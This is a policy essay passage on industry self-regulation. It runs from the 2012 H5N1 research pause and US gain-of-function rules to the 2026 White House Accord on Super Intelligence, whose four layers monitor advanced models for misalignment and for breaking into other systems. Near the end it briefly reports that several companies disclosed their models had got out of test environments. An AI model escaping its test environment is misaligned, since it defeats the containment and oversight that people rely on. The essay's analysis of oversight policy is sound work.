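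That December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They said they wanted to give governments and organisations time to discuss the matter.

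The World Health Organization held a closed consultation in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Its 22 participants included both lead researchers, representatives of the two journals, funders, directors of influenza laboratories that work with the organisation, and officials from countries that had supplied the viruses. Ethics was almost the only other field represented. Most participants therefore studied influenza, funded that research or hoped to publish it.

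The participants recommended extending the pause, without setting an end date. They also favoured, though not unanimously, publishing both papers in full after a delay, because nobody had a workable system for giving the missing details only to the people who needed them. Health officials in countries with H5N1 might have used the list of mutations to watch for dangerous strains. Indonesia and Vietnam, where the original viruses came from, could fairly have objected to being refused the results.

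In March the American board looked at revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Everyone seems to have kept to the pause, which lasted a year. Forty researchers ended it in January 2013, except for laboratories in the United States or with American funding, which were to wait until the US government set its terms. The government did so the following month. As with the halt of 1974, the researchers were few and knew one another, and the main funder was preparing rules.

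The consultation weakened one public measure, the board's advice to withhold the details. It did not take the place of a law, since Congress was not seriously considering one, and American officials went on to make a good deal of policy:

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies must review the research they fund on 15 pathogens and toxins for possible misuse |
| October 2014 | Government halts new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, after accidents at federal laboratories |
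| December 2017 | Funding resumes, with a health department panel to review the riskiest proposals |
| May 2024 | White House science office issues a broader policy, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a replacement policy within 120 days |

Public disclosure remained weak. The panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of projects, and a journalist revealed in 2019 that it had approved more influenza work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. Trump signed his order one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Officials missed the deadline for the replacement policy, so at the start of 2026 a halt was in force and the rules that would replace it were not settled.

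All of these rules relied mainly on federal money. In his order, Trump asked officials to work out how to cover privately funded research too, with new legislation if necessary. Congress had failed to close that gap in 1978. Since 2024, Senator Rand Paul has proposed having an independent board decide on risky research, instead of the agencies that fund it. Kennedy had wanted a similar arrangement for recombinant DNA.

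### The King's guests and the President's

King Charles was one of two heads of state who brought AI executives together in September 2026. His meeting led to the ten Dumfries House Principles for human-centred AI, published in December. A British monarch can invite executives but has no power over their companies, and by convention stays out of arguments about legislation. The principles bind nobody unless a company or a regulator adopts them. They are also too new to have played much part in any debate over a law.

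Washington was a different matter, because the host could sign or veto one. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should:

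- monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it too;
- have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps. Trump also talked of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD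 Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The outside auditor makes the accord stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s, but both require companies to have certain procedures without limiting how dangerous their products may be. An AI company could set up all four layers and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe.

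Some politicians used the accord as a reason against legislation on the day the companies signed it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation after the meeting. Instead of saying what he wanted in a bill, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review. Vance spent part of the day praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

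That same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a stronger measure, a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless someone objects, and Senator Ted Cruz objected.

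Cruz did not cite the accord. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that federal standards should also address the growing variety of state laws, and that Congress should not rush to legislate. He was working with senators from both parties on another bill about catastrophic risks. Brian Schatz, one of Warner's co-sponsors, drew the opposite conclusion from the day's events and asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would really regulate themselves.

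Warner's bill would almost certainly have failed that day even without the accord. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the executives' warnings as meeting intransigence in Washington, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Trump opposed regulation and that Congress had no consensus. The theory predicts that an industry will offer very little to prevent a law this unlikely to pass, and the accord did consist partly of steps the companies had already promised. The companies may have been more concerned about public opinion, as the chemical companies were in 1989, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments.

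The accord could still help or hinder a later bill. Its signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually have good reason to make the four steps compulsory. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Signing did not stop Amodei from asking for a law, and in November he set out what one should contain.

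The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. A critical report from these auditors would help anyone arguing for legislation, provided that legislators heard about it. But under the accord, each company's auditors report to a committee of its own directors.
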